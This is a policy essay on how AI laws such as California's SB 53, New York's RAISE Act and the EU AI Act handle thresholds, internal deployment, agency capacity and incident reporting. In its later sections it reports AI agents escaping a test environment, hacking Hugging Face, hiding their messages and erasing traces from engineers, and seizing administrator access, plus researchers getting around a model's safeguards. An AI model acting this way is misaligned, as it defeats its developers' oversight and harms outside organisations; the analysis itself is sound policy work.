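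Thresholds for AI may be becoming outdated too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Biden's executive order set a threshold of $10^{26}$. Both thresholds date from a time when companies improved their models mainly through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a shift to "reasoning" models, which give better answers by using more computing power each time they run. A training threshold does not count the computing power used to run a model.

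Caputo also suspected that pretraining was reaching its limits, though other researchers disputed this even then. Either way, a second route to higher capability weakens the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model based on its abilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, but officials would first have to know about the model and have it tested. Caputo expects an office with few staff to rely on the compute threshold instead.

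The Audio Home Recording Act, the 1992 law on home taping, failed because of one definition. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become standard in American homes, so it added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. But the Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court ruled that the Act did not apply, because the Rio copied music only from hard drives. The judges accepted that their ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

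People also exploit bad definitions. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviets then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so it was never technically in orbit. An AI developer could similarly train a model that falls just under a law's threshold.

The best defense of a crude proxy is that it can still be worth having, as speed limits are, and that a determined agency can fix it quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside the rule. The department later banned the redesigned chips too, with a rule that took effect in less than a week, but by then the loophole had been open for a year.

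Testing what a model can do would serve a law's purpose better than measuring what went into building it, but test results are also proxies. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that a test becomes less informative once developers optimise for it, and that regulators who respond by writing a new test are always behind developers.

### Rules that outlast their usefulness

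Critics of early regulation doubt that legislatures will repeal a bad rule soon enough to limit its harm. The best known is Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who argues for "permissionless innovation". He thinks companies should not need approval before they build something, and that the government should enforce existing laws and otherwise rely on voluntary standards.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) expects members of the Congress that convenes in January 2027 to want heavy-handed rules. Because the president prefers a light touch and can veto any bill, Londoño sees room for a modest law that addresses the core concerns.

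*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the legal case for restraint. Legislators cannot learn enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it. Large companies know more and have more at stake than the average voter, so they shape the rules, often to the disadvantage of smaller rivals. Agencies then find the rules too laborious to revise, so the rules can lock in early designs and protect the companies that were there first. The general law on fraud, negligence and contracts applies to AI just as it applied to earlier inventions. Dickinson traces the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation back to the printing press, and thinks new law should be "rare, modest, and general".

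Nuclear power is the usual example of the harm overregulation can do. Strict rules arguably made nuclear plants too expensive to compete, so countries burned more fossil fuel instead, and the air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. These deaths are easy to overlook because they resulted from not building nuclear plants. Winter and Bullock set out this argument, but they reject the conclusion that AI needs no regulation.

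They reply that the same physics also produced nuclear weapons, and nobody wants permissionless innovation in those. The case for leaving AI alone rests on an unstated assumption that AI will turn out more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons, and so depends on doubts about how capable it will become. This is a good answer to anyone who wants no AI law at all, but it is less useful for choosing a law, because a government can ban private nuclear weapons and still overregulate nuclear power.

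Dickinson's reliance on general law also has a gap, because courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed. A lawsuit is a reasonable remedy when a chatbot defames someone, but it is hard to see what one would add after a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the worst outcomes feared by people who expect transformative AI soon.

Lock-in is also uncertain. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, and its definition accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature repealed that definition and wrote a better one. The EU took only eight months to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. But in both cases, companies stood to gain from the change. No such companies push to fix a rule that is too weak, so weak rules may last longer than strict ones.

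This may be why people who want more regulation also worry about lock-in. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, calls the AI Act an important step but fears that it was premature and will be hard to amend. The Act does not cover defence, labour market disruption or the concentration of power.

### Rules that begin at release

Product laws usually apply when a product goes on sale. For AI that may be too late, because developers use their best models themselves before anyone else can. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, made this case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The most valuable use of a very capable model may be to automate AI research. A company that does this pulls ahead of its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep more of its best AI in-house instead of selling it. Recursive self-improvement,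 in which AI helps build better AI, could then continue for a long time without a release that would trigger the law.

A law triggered by a model's general release does not cover the period when only the developer is using it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public could. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that staff reported the model made them four times as productive on average. Such a law would not have applied to Mythos Preview even after the announcement, because Anthropic gave the model only to a small group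 of cybersecurity partners and planned no general release, given its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

However, the law already covers more than this argument suggests. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed. In most, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and a few explicitly included internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) looked more closely at four frameworks as they stood in January 2026.

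| Framework | How it reaches internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must plan for the risks and send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months | No definition of "extensive" internal use; the state gets summaries, not test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same duties, and developers must register | The same gaps; no whistleblower protection; only models with a link to New York |
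| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covers a model that a company builds into a system for its own use | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, 2025) | Developers must hand over code and model weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company |

California therefore now regulates companies' internal use of AI models, and New York will do so from January 2027. But as Delaney and colleagues explain, both states require companies to describe how they manage the risk and then follow that description, without setting a minimum standard. A company could comply by writing a weak plan and following it. Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers must disclose about their internal models. They propose questions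 a regulator could ask, such as how long the models work without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Another weakness is that a model can change substantially between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to more internal tools. By March its abilities may be quite different. Yet the company may have had nothing to report in between, because it sets its own criteria for which changes matter and each one looked minor. The company would eventually produce its quarterly summary, but nobody outside could check it against the underlying data.

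Regulators also have trouble knowing what to ask for. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but a model used only inside the company gets none of this attention. Officials can't demand documents about a model they don't know exists, and they may need those documents to learn that it does. The nuclear industry avoids this problem by having government inspectors on site. State AI laws mostly rely on companies to report incidents, and California also relies on employees to come forward.

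A stricter answer would be to regulate before a model exists. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that testing before release comes too late, because by then someone could steal or leak the dangerous model. It proposes that governments define some systems as too risky to build. Such systems are hard to define. When a developer uses a model to write code for the next one, the model is doing useful work and is also part of an experiment, so a broad rule would restrict a lot of ordinary research.

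Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up too. They suggest giving such figures to regulators in confidence, but that would help only if the regulators had people who could interpret them.

### Agencies without the means

Gary Marchant, who named the pacing problem, wrote in 2020 that existing agencies "lack the legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively. Dickinson quotes this to explain how industry ends up writing its own rules, since officials who don't understand a technology have to ask the companies that do.

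The budgets show how large the shortfall is. In 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million to the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which tests frontier models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had more than $900 million that year, at least 90 times as much. The UK's AI Security Institute, which does the same job as the US centre, gets roughly ten times its funding, according to Winter and Bullock.

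Pay makes this worse. Winter and Bullock write that private pay packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. A package two orders of magnitude above a $150,000 salary would be $15 million, more than the American centre's whole allotment for 2024. Hiring in the US government is also slow and outdated, and the EU faces political pressure to spread jobs among its member states' nationals.

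The comparison with nuclear power partly overstates the problem, because the commission licenses and inspects more than 90 reactors, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. The Biden administration proposed that frontier developers regularly report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. A competent AI regulator could therefore be far smaller than the nuclear one. But the American testing centre relies on companies to share their models voluntarily and cannot order them to change anything, so it is not a regulator.

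A small agency can also be effective only if the industry stays small. Caputo worries that many more companies could reach the frontier if progress comes to depend less on enormous training runs. An office that could follow five developers might then have to follow fifty, which might use different methods and work in different countries.

Britain is the best evidence that governments can fix this shortage of expertise. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and Keir Starmer's Labour government both made hiring researchers from frontier developers a performance target for the AI Security Institute. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, calls the AI safety institutes the main success of the two years after ChatGPT's release, because they built expertise and met much less resistance than binding rules did. The shortage therefore follows from choices about budgets and hiring,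 which governments can change, though Winter and Bullock expect recruiting experts and setting up secure testing to take years.

### Laws that backfire

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction still oppose regulating it because they think regulation would raise the risk. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this through a series of very short stories, some of which contradict each other on purpose. The author doesn't expect all of them to come true, but strongly expects more than one of the dynamics they illustrate to occur if heavy regulation passes.

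A common argument is that a timely law could still fail because it doesn't bind every developer. If it slows careful developers and leaves others alone, less careful ones may take the lead. Winter and Bullock use this argument against strict precaution. They doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

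This argument holds only if the law slows developers noticeably and their rivals are close behind and less careful. Current American laws hardly meet the first condition, because publishing a safety policy and sending a summary every three months takes almost no resources away from training a model. A licensing system or a compulsory pause could easily cause a noticeable delay.

Within a single country, competition can be a reason to regulate, because a developer that is cautious on its own loses ground to careless competitors, while a law slows them all. Governments also have some power over foreign companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any company that sells AI in Europe, wherever it is based. But the threat of losing customers does little to restrain a foreign developer that uses its best model only internally.

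Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, could also increase the danger. For instance, leading developers might help write a safety test that their own models pass, and the government would then certify dangerous models as safe. In the comments on the post *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who want regulation to prevent extinction haven't thought much about how capture might defeat that purpose. He could be right, and so could another commenter, who wrote that these people admit regulation often misfires but believe a world without it is even more doomed.

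The other common argument is political. Leicht argued in December 2024 that safety advocates had used up their political support too early. To justify strict rules for dangers that had not yet appeared, they had to describe those dangers vividly. Some policymakers came to see AI-designed pathogens as a much more urgent threat than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility. Early rules also impose burdens immediately, while their benefits come later, if at all, which makes it easy to recruit opponents. Leicht expected the coalition that had fought SB 1047 to return better organised for the next bill.

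Events since then have partly supported this. Seven weeks after the article appeared, Trump cancelled Biden's executive order, which Leicht had described as in peril. But California passed SB 53 within a year of the veto, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, so the early fights did not ruin the chances of later bills. They may have reduced what opponents had to accept, since SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did.

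A weak law could also use up political support if it lets legislators feel they have dealt with AI. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* favors an international ban on superintelligence until somebody can prove it safe, and concedes that light-touch rules in the meantime can't do much to reduce the risk of extinction directly. Their value would have to be indirect, such as giving officials information and experience for a stronger law. So far there is little sign that weak laws crowd out strong ones. After California and New York acted, Senate negotiators still drafted a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models. That bill stalled, but the disputes over it in Washington were about federal power and the fate of state laws, not about whether the states had already done enough.

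### How much depends on the timeline

The internal-use problem depends most on short timelines, because the shortest forecasts assume that AI will speed up research inside the companies. If progress were slow and AI affected people mainly through the products they buy, a rule triggered by release would cover most of what it needed to.

Misspecified rules are a problem however soon transformative AI arrives. The Audio Home Recording Act, for example, failed for reasons unrelated to it. A rule that relies on a proxy goes out of date as the technology changes, so rapid progress mostly makes the same failure happen sooner. Agencies are also short of staff on any timeline, but a government with ten years can train people, whereas two years would force it to hire them from the industry or manage without.

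Lock-in matters less if transformative AI is only a few years away. The costs of nuclear regulation built up over decades, whereas a clumsy rule on frontier models passed in 2027 would have only two years to do damage by 2029. The rule could do decades of damage if the forecast is wrong, which is why the objection about lock-in appeals most to people who doubt the forecast.

Short timelines strengthen one version of the backfire argument and weaken the other. Losing a few months to a rival matters more if those months decide who builds transformative AI first. But saving political support makes sense only if there will be a later opportunity to use it. Leicht's advice assumes that smaller accidents will come first and alarm the public, and Leicht concedes that it is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly. Leicht adds that advocates who believed in 2023 that they had only one chance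 should arguably have pushed harder.

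## What have the AI laws already in force achieved?

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when, in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. Although this was the kind of event SB 53's supporters worry about, the state said it did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

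A law can be useful without catching every incident, so this supports the sceptics less clearly than it seems to. The new AI laws have clearly made companies publish documents, but it is much harder to show that officials learned something from those documents and acted on it, or that any developer did something it would not otherwise have done.

### What California requires

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, in practice a handful. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when it finds one, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) from theft. If it changes the framework, it must publish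 the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable by the state. The leading American developers had published safety frameworks before the law passed, so the main change was that breaking their own rules became illegal.

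Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If the threat is imminent, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities, as the California Assembly analysis of the bill explains. The law counts four kinds of event as critical:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
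- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much every 26 minutes. If it cared only about the fine, it would rather pay than delay a release by a day. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, though one incident could involve several violations and companies also care about their reputations.

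The law also protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A programmer on another team who noticed escaped AI agents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

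### Where the design came from

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. Its central idea was "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so the government should require them to disclose what they know and should ensure that someone independent can check it.

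For verification, Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting whistleblowers, giving legal protection to outside researchers who test models, and setting up a system for reporting harm after release. They also recommended that governments be able to update the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers, and to replace the measure if it stops working.

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to include many of these ideas, as he describes in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The ideas about disclosure fared better than those about outside checks. The law requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any, and it gives independent testers no new legal protection.

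The law also became harder to update. A draft had let the attorney general write rules, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects to Congress copying this arrangement. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, so it could plausibly act on an annual recommendation. Congress passes far fewer, so a federal version could stay out of date for years.

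### The first year on paper

SB 53 has produced written public commitments from large developers. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a framework written to comply with the law, in addition to its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone can now compare what a large developer promised with what it did, and the state can sue if the two don't match.

Nobody outside the government can say how many incidents developers reported in 2026. The California Legislature exempted the incident reports from the state's public records law, along with the summaries of risks from internal use. The emergency office does not have to publish anonymous, combined information until 2027. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed report of a security failure could help someone repeat it, but the public also can't tell whether officials acted on any reports they received.

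The most substantial study of the law so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. It is mainly a guide to implementing the law. It discusses which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports, and argues that early choices on these questions will shape how California manages risk for years.

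Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law is supposed to produce evidence that legislators can later use to write better rules. On that view, SB 53 should be judged by whether officials know more than they would have without it, rather than by whether it prevents accidents in its first year.

According to the study, California still needs to strengthen the system of people and organisations able to assess models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, which could change the risks faster than the present law assumes. These gaps are serious for anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years. The criticisms come from people sympathetic to the law's approach. Scott Singer, the study's lead writer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Cuéllar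 helped write both before moving to Anthropic. Their criticisms are therefore stronger evidence than their favourable view of the law's design.

Mandatory transparency has support beyond the people who designed these laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This reasonably answers worries about lock-in, because a duty to publish a safety plan won't go out of date as fast as a duty to run a particular test. But a transparency law only works if it makes companies disclose the events that matter.

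### Why the hack did not count

SB 53 mostly defines an incident by the damage it does. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face attack, but the attack could not qualify as a loss of control under the law because it did not kill or injure anyone.

The rule on deception comes closer. *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) describes how the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, then tried to erase the traces so that OpenAI's engineers would not find out. That sounds like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. But the law also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue for months about whether a break-in at one company shows that. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's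 incidents had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

This rule is misspecified in the way the previous section described. Legislators wanted early warning of dangerous AI, but they chose deaths and injuries as the main proxy, which usually occur too late for a warning to be useful. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses as well as crashes.

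SB 1047 might have done better. It would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the bill. He has a point about reporting, though OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued about how much the hack raised the risk. The bill would also have required a way to shut models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics thought this was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source developers.

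Even with a better definition, companies could have reported only the incidents they noticed. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, the company had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. An incident that a company hasn't noticed will also be missing from its quarterly summary of internal risks. Self-reporting therefore gives officials the least information about the companies with the worst monitoring.

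In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident, but probably not another episode in the complaint, in which swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger security rules against models that get around a developer's internal controls. But for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, agents that take over their developer's systems are at least as alarming as agents that attack another company, and officials would want to hear about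 both.

### Would other AI laws have caught it?

New York and Illinois have followed California's SB 53 with similar laws that require safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This is evidence that SB 53 influenced other legislatures, but not that its model works, since Illinois legislators began copying it before they could have known how California's first year would turn out.

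| Law | Heaviest duties fall on | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with models above $10^{26}$ operations and revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same companies | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
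| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Models above $10^{25}$ operations | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would give officials a much earlier warning than California's 15 days. But the deadline applies only to events that count as incidents, and if New York's regulator reads "critical" as narrowly as California did, the Hugging Face attack would not have counted there either. New York's law, the RAISE Act, is not yet in force, so it has no enforcement record. The Illinois law is at most a little over a year old, and there is no good evidence yet that it has changed what developers do.

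The EU requires more. Since August 2025, every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

The Act states these duties briefly, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to obey the Act, but it could use methods other than those in the code.

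The code handles cyberattacks better than SB 53 does. Its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. It is uncertain whether this requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, and the agents were running on experimental models.

Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most capable models. European officials should therefore get far more information than Californian ones. These reports are confidential, so the public can't see whether the office has used one to demand a change.

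The office could not fine anyone over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Before then, it had said it would work with signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code instead of treating them as lawbreakers. Four months is little time to investigate a company, hear its defence and reach a decision, so the lack of a track record doesn't show the powers are useless. The fines are at least large enough to matter, since the maximum for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

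### Older laws moved faster

California responded to the hack chiefly with laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

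The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or interfere with the community at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by promising that it tested experimental models under strict control, and that it endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 could still play a supporting role here, because it forbids a company from breaking such policies if they are part of its published framework, and the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes.

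The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and the court has not yet ruled.

The investigation is also the best example so far of officials obtaining information about a frontier developer and using it. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the number became a central part of the lawsuit. But the office says that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the state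 knows little about most of the incidents, even though it has the power to demand documents.

Similarly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The federal investigation advanced at almost the same pace as California's, as Duball describes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

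The FTC relies on its long-standing power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company falsely tells customers that it constantly monitors its models, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive, even if no law required the monitoring. This makes some voluntary safety promises enforceable, but companies could respond by promising less. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Anthropic takes the investigation seriously and has said that it could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models, but neither has happened so far.

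This supports Dickinson's argument that general law can handle new technology. Bonta and the FTC didn't need a legislature to define a frontier model or a critical incident before they started. But they started after an attack had become public. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI, and OpenAI chose to announce it. Neither would necessarily happen if a model did something dangerous entirely inside the company that built it. The advantage of the new laws was supposed to be early notice of such events.

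### Did any developer change its conduct?

OpenAI says that since the hack it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. Constantin reports that the company also began rewriting its safety rules. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. The attack and the publicity explain these changes in behaviour better than SB 53 does, since the state said the law had not even required a report.

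The outside scrutiny was also voluntary. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the hack, but Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that OpenAI decided whether to admit them, when, and what they could examine. Carson wants a law requiring companies to report incidents during internal training and testing and to preserve the records.

SB 53 may still have had effects that are hard to see. A company that knows it can be sued for breaking its framework may follow it more carefully, or it may write a vaguer one. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports stricter rules, told CalMatters that the law may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". That seems a fair guess, but nobody has measured it. It would be hard to measure because there are only a few large developers, most of them already had safety frameworks,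 and several came under the EU's rules five months before California's took effect. If one of them did become more careful in 2026, a researcher would struggle to tell whether the cause was California's law, the EU's rules or fear of being responsible for another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

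## Can laws be written so that they take effect sooner?

Most AI laws took effect long after legislators had agreed on them. Legislators control much of this delay, because they decide whether a law binds companies directly or only after an agency writes rules, and what happens if the agency is late. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) lists several ways to draft laws so that they take effect sooner. Members of Congress put some of these into bills and outlines in the second half of 2026.

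### Duties, deadlines and defaults

A legislature can avoid much of the wait by spelling out a duty in the statute itself. If a law leaves an agency to decide which AI incidents companies must report, nobody has to report anything until the agency decides. Reporting can start on the first day if the law lists the incidents, as California's SB 53 does. This helps explain how SB 53 could apply three months after Newsom signed it. But if legislators get a detail wrong, they have to pass another law to correct it. SB 53's list doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, and no official can add to the list.

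When legislators don't know enough to settle the details of a law, they can give an agency a deadline for settling them. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, wants several federal bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the national laboratories, to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Kornbluh compares these to the biosafety levels that health officials set for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Kelly's plan gives the federal bodies six months, which is ambitious given that Europe's standards bodies took 41 months from the Commission's request to publish their first AI standard.

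Agencies often miss deadlines, partly because little happens when they do. The usual remedy is a lawsuit in which a judge sets a later deadline, and companies that dislike the coming rule benefit from every month of delay. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write the country's main hazardous waste rules. The EPA took 43 months, and finished only after opponents of the delay had sued.

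Congress took a tougher approach in the hazardous waste amendments of 1984, which gave the EPA a series of dates by which it had to set treatment standards for different groups of waste. The last date was 8 May 1990. If the agency had no standard for a listed waste by then, companies could no longer put that waste in landfills, with very few exceptions. Lawyers call a default rule like this a "hammer". The EPA issued its five main sets of standards on schedule, in some cases on the last possible day.

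The hammer probably worked because it made companies that produced waste want the EPA to finish the rules. They would normally have welcomed delay, but if the agency didn't finish, they faced a total ban, which was worse for them than almost any standard it might write.

The default was softer for wastes due in 1988 and 1989. Companies could keep using landfills that met certain technical requirements if they certified that no practical treatment was available. The EPA left some wastes to this default and did not deal with them until 1990. Courts later sent parts of the rules back to the agency. The whole programme took five and a half years, which is longer than what counts as short timelines. The 1984 law is therefore good evidence that a harsh default makes an agency meet its deadlines, but weak evidence that an agency can write difficult rules in six months.

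An AI version might give an agency six months to publish safety standards, and forbid companies to release models above a certain size until it did. Developers would then have a strong reason to help the agency finish, but an equally strong reason to ask Congress to postpone the deadline, as the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI when the standards were late. The threat of a ban would motivate developers to help only if they believed Congress would let it take effect.

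Standards for AI would also be harder to write than standards for waste. The EPA could base its standards on treatments that already existed, such as incineration, but nobody yet has a test that reliably shows a frontier model to be safe. If missing a deadline triggered a default rule, an agency might issue a poor standard to meet the deadline, and companies could then release dangerous models with official approval. A default that banned only public release would also not restrict internal use.

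### Emergency shutdown powers

When a legislature creates an emergency power, it decides in advance who may use it, what evidence they need and how far they may go. An official can then give an order within hours, without waiting for a new law.

The US government had to improvise in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and could get it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. According to Anthropic, this led the Commerce Department to impose export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody until the department lifted the controls later that month (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

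The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government relied on ad hoc powers of doubtful legality, not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. It takes no position on whether the controls were wise. Its objection is a good reason to pass a proper emergency law, even for people who fear that officials would abuse it, because without one officials still act, but with fewer limits.

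Two House bills from July 2026 would create such a power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), by the organisation Canary, analyses the FRONTIER Act in detail.

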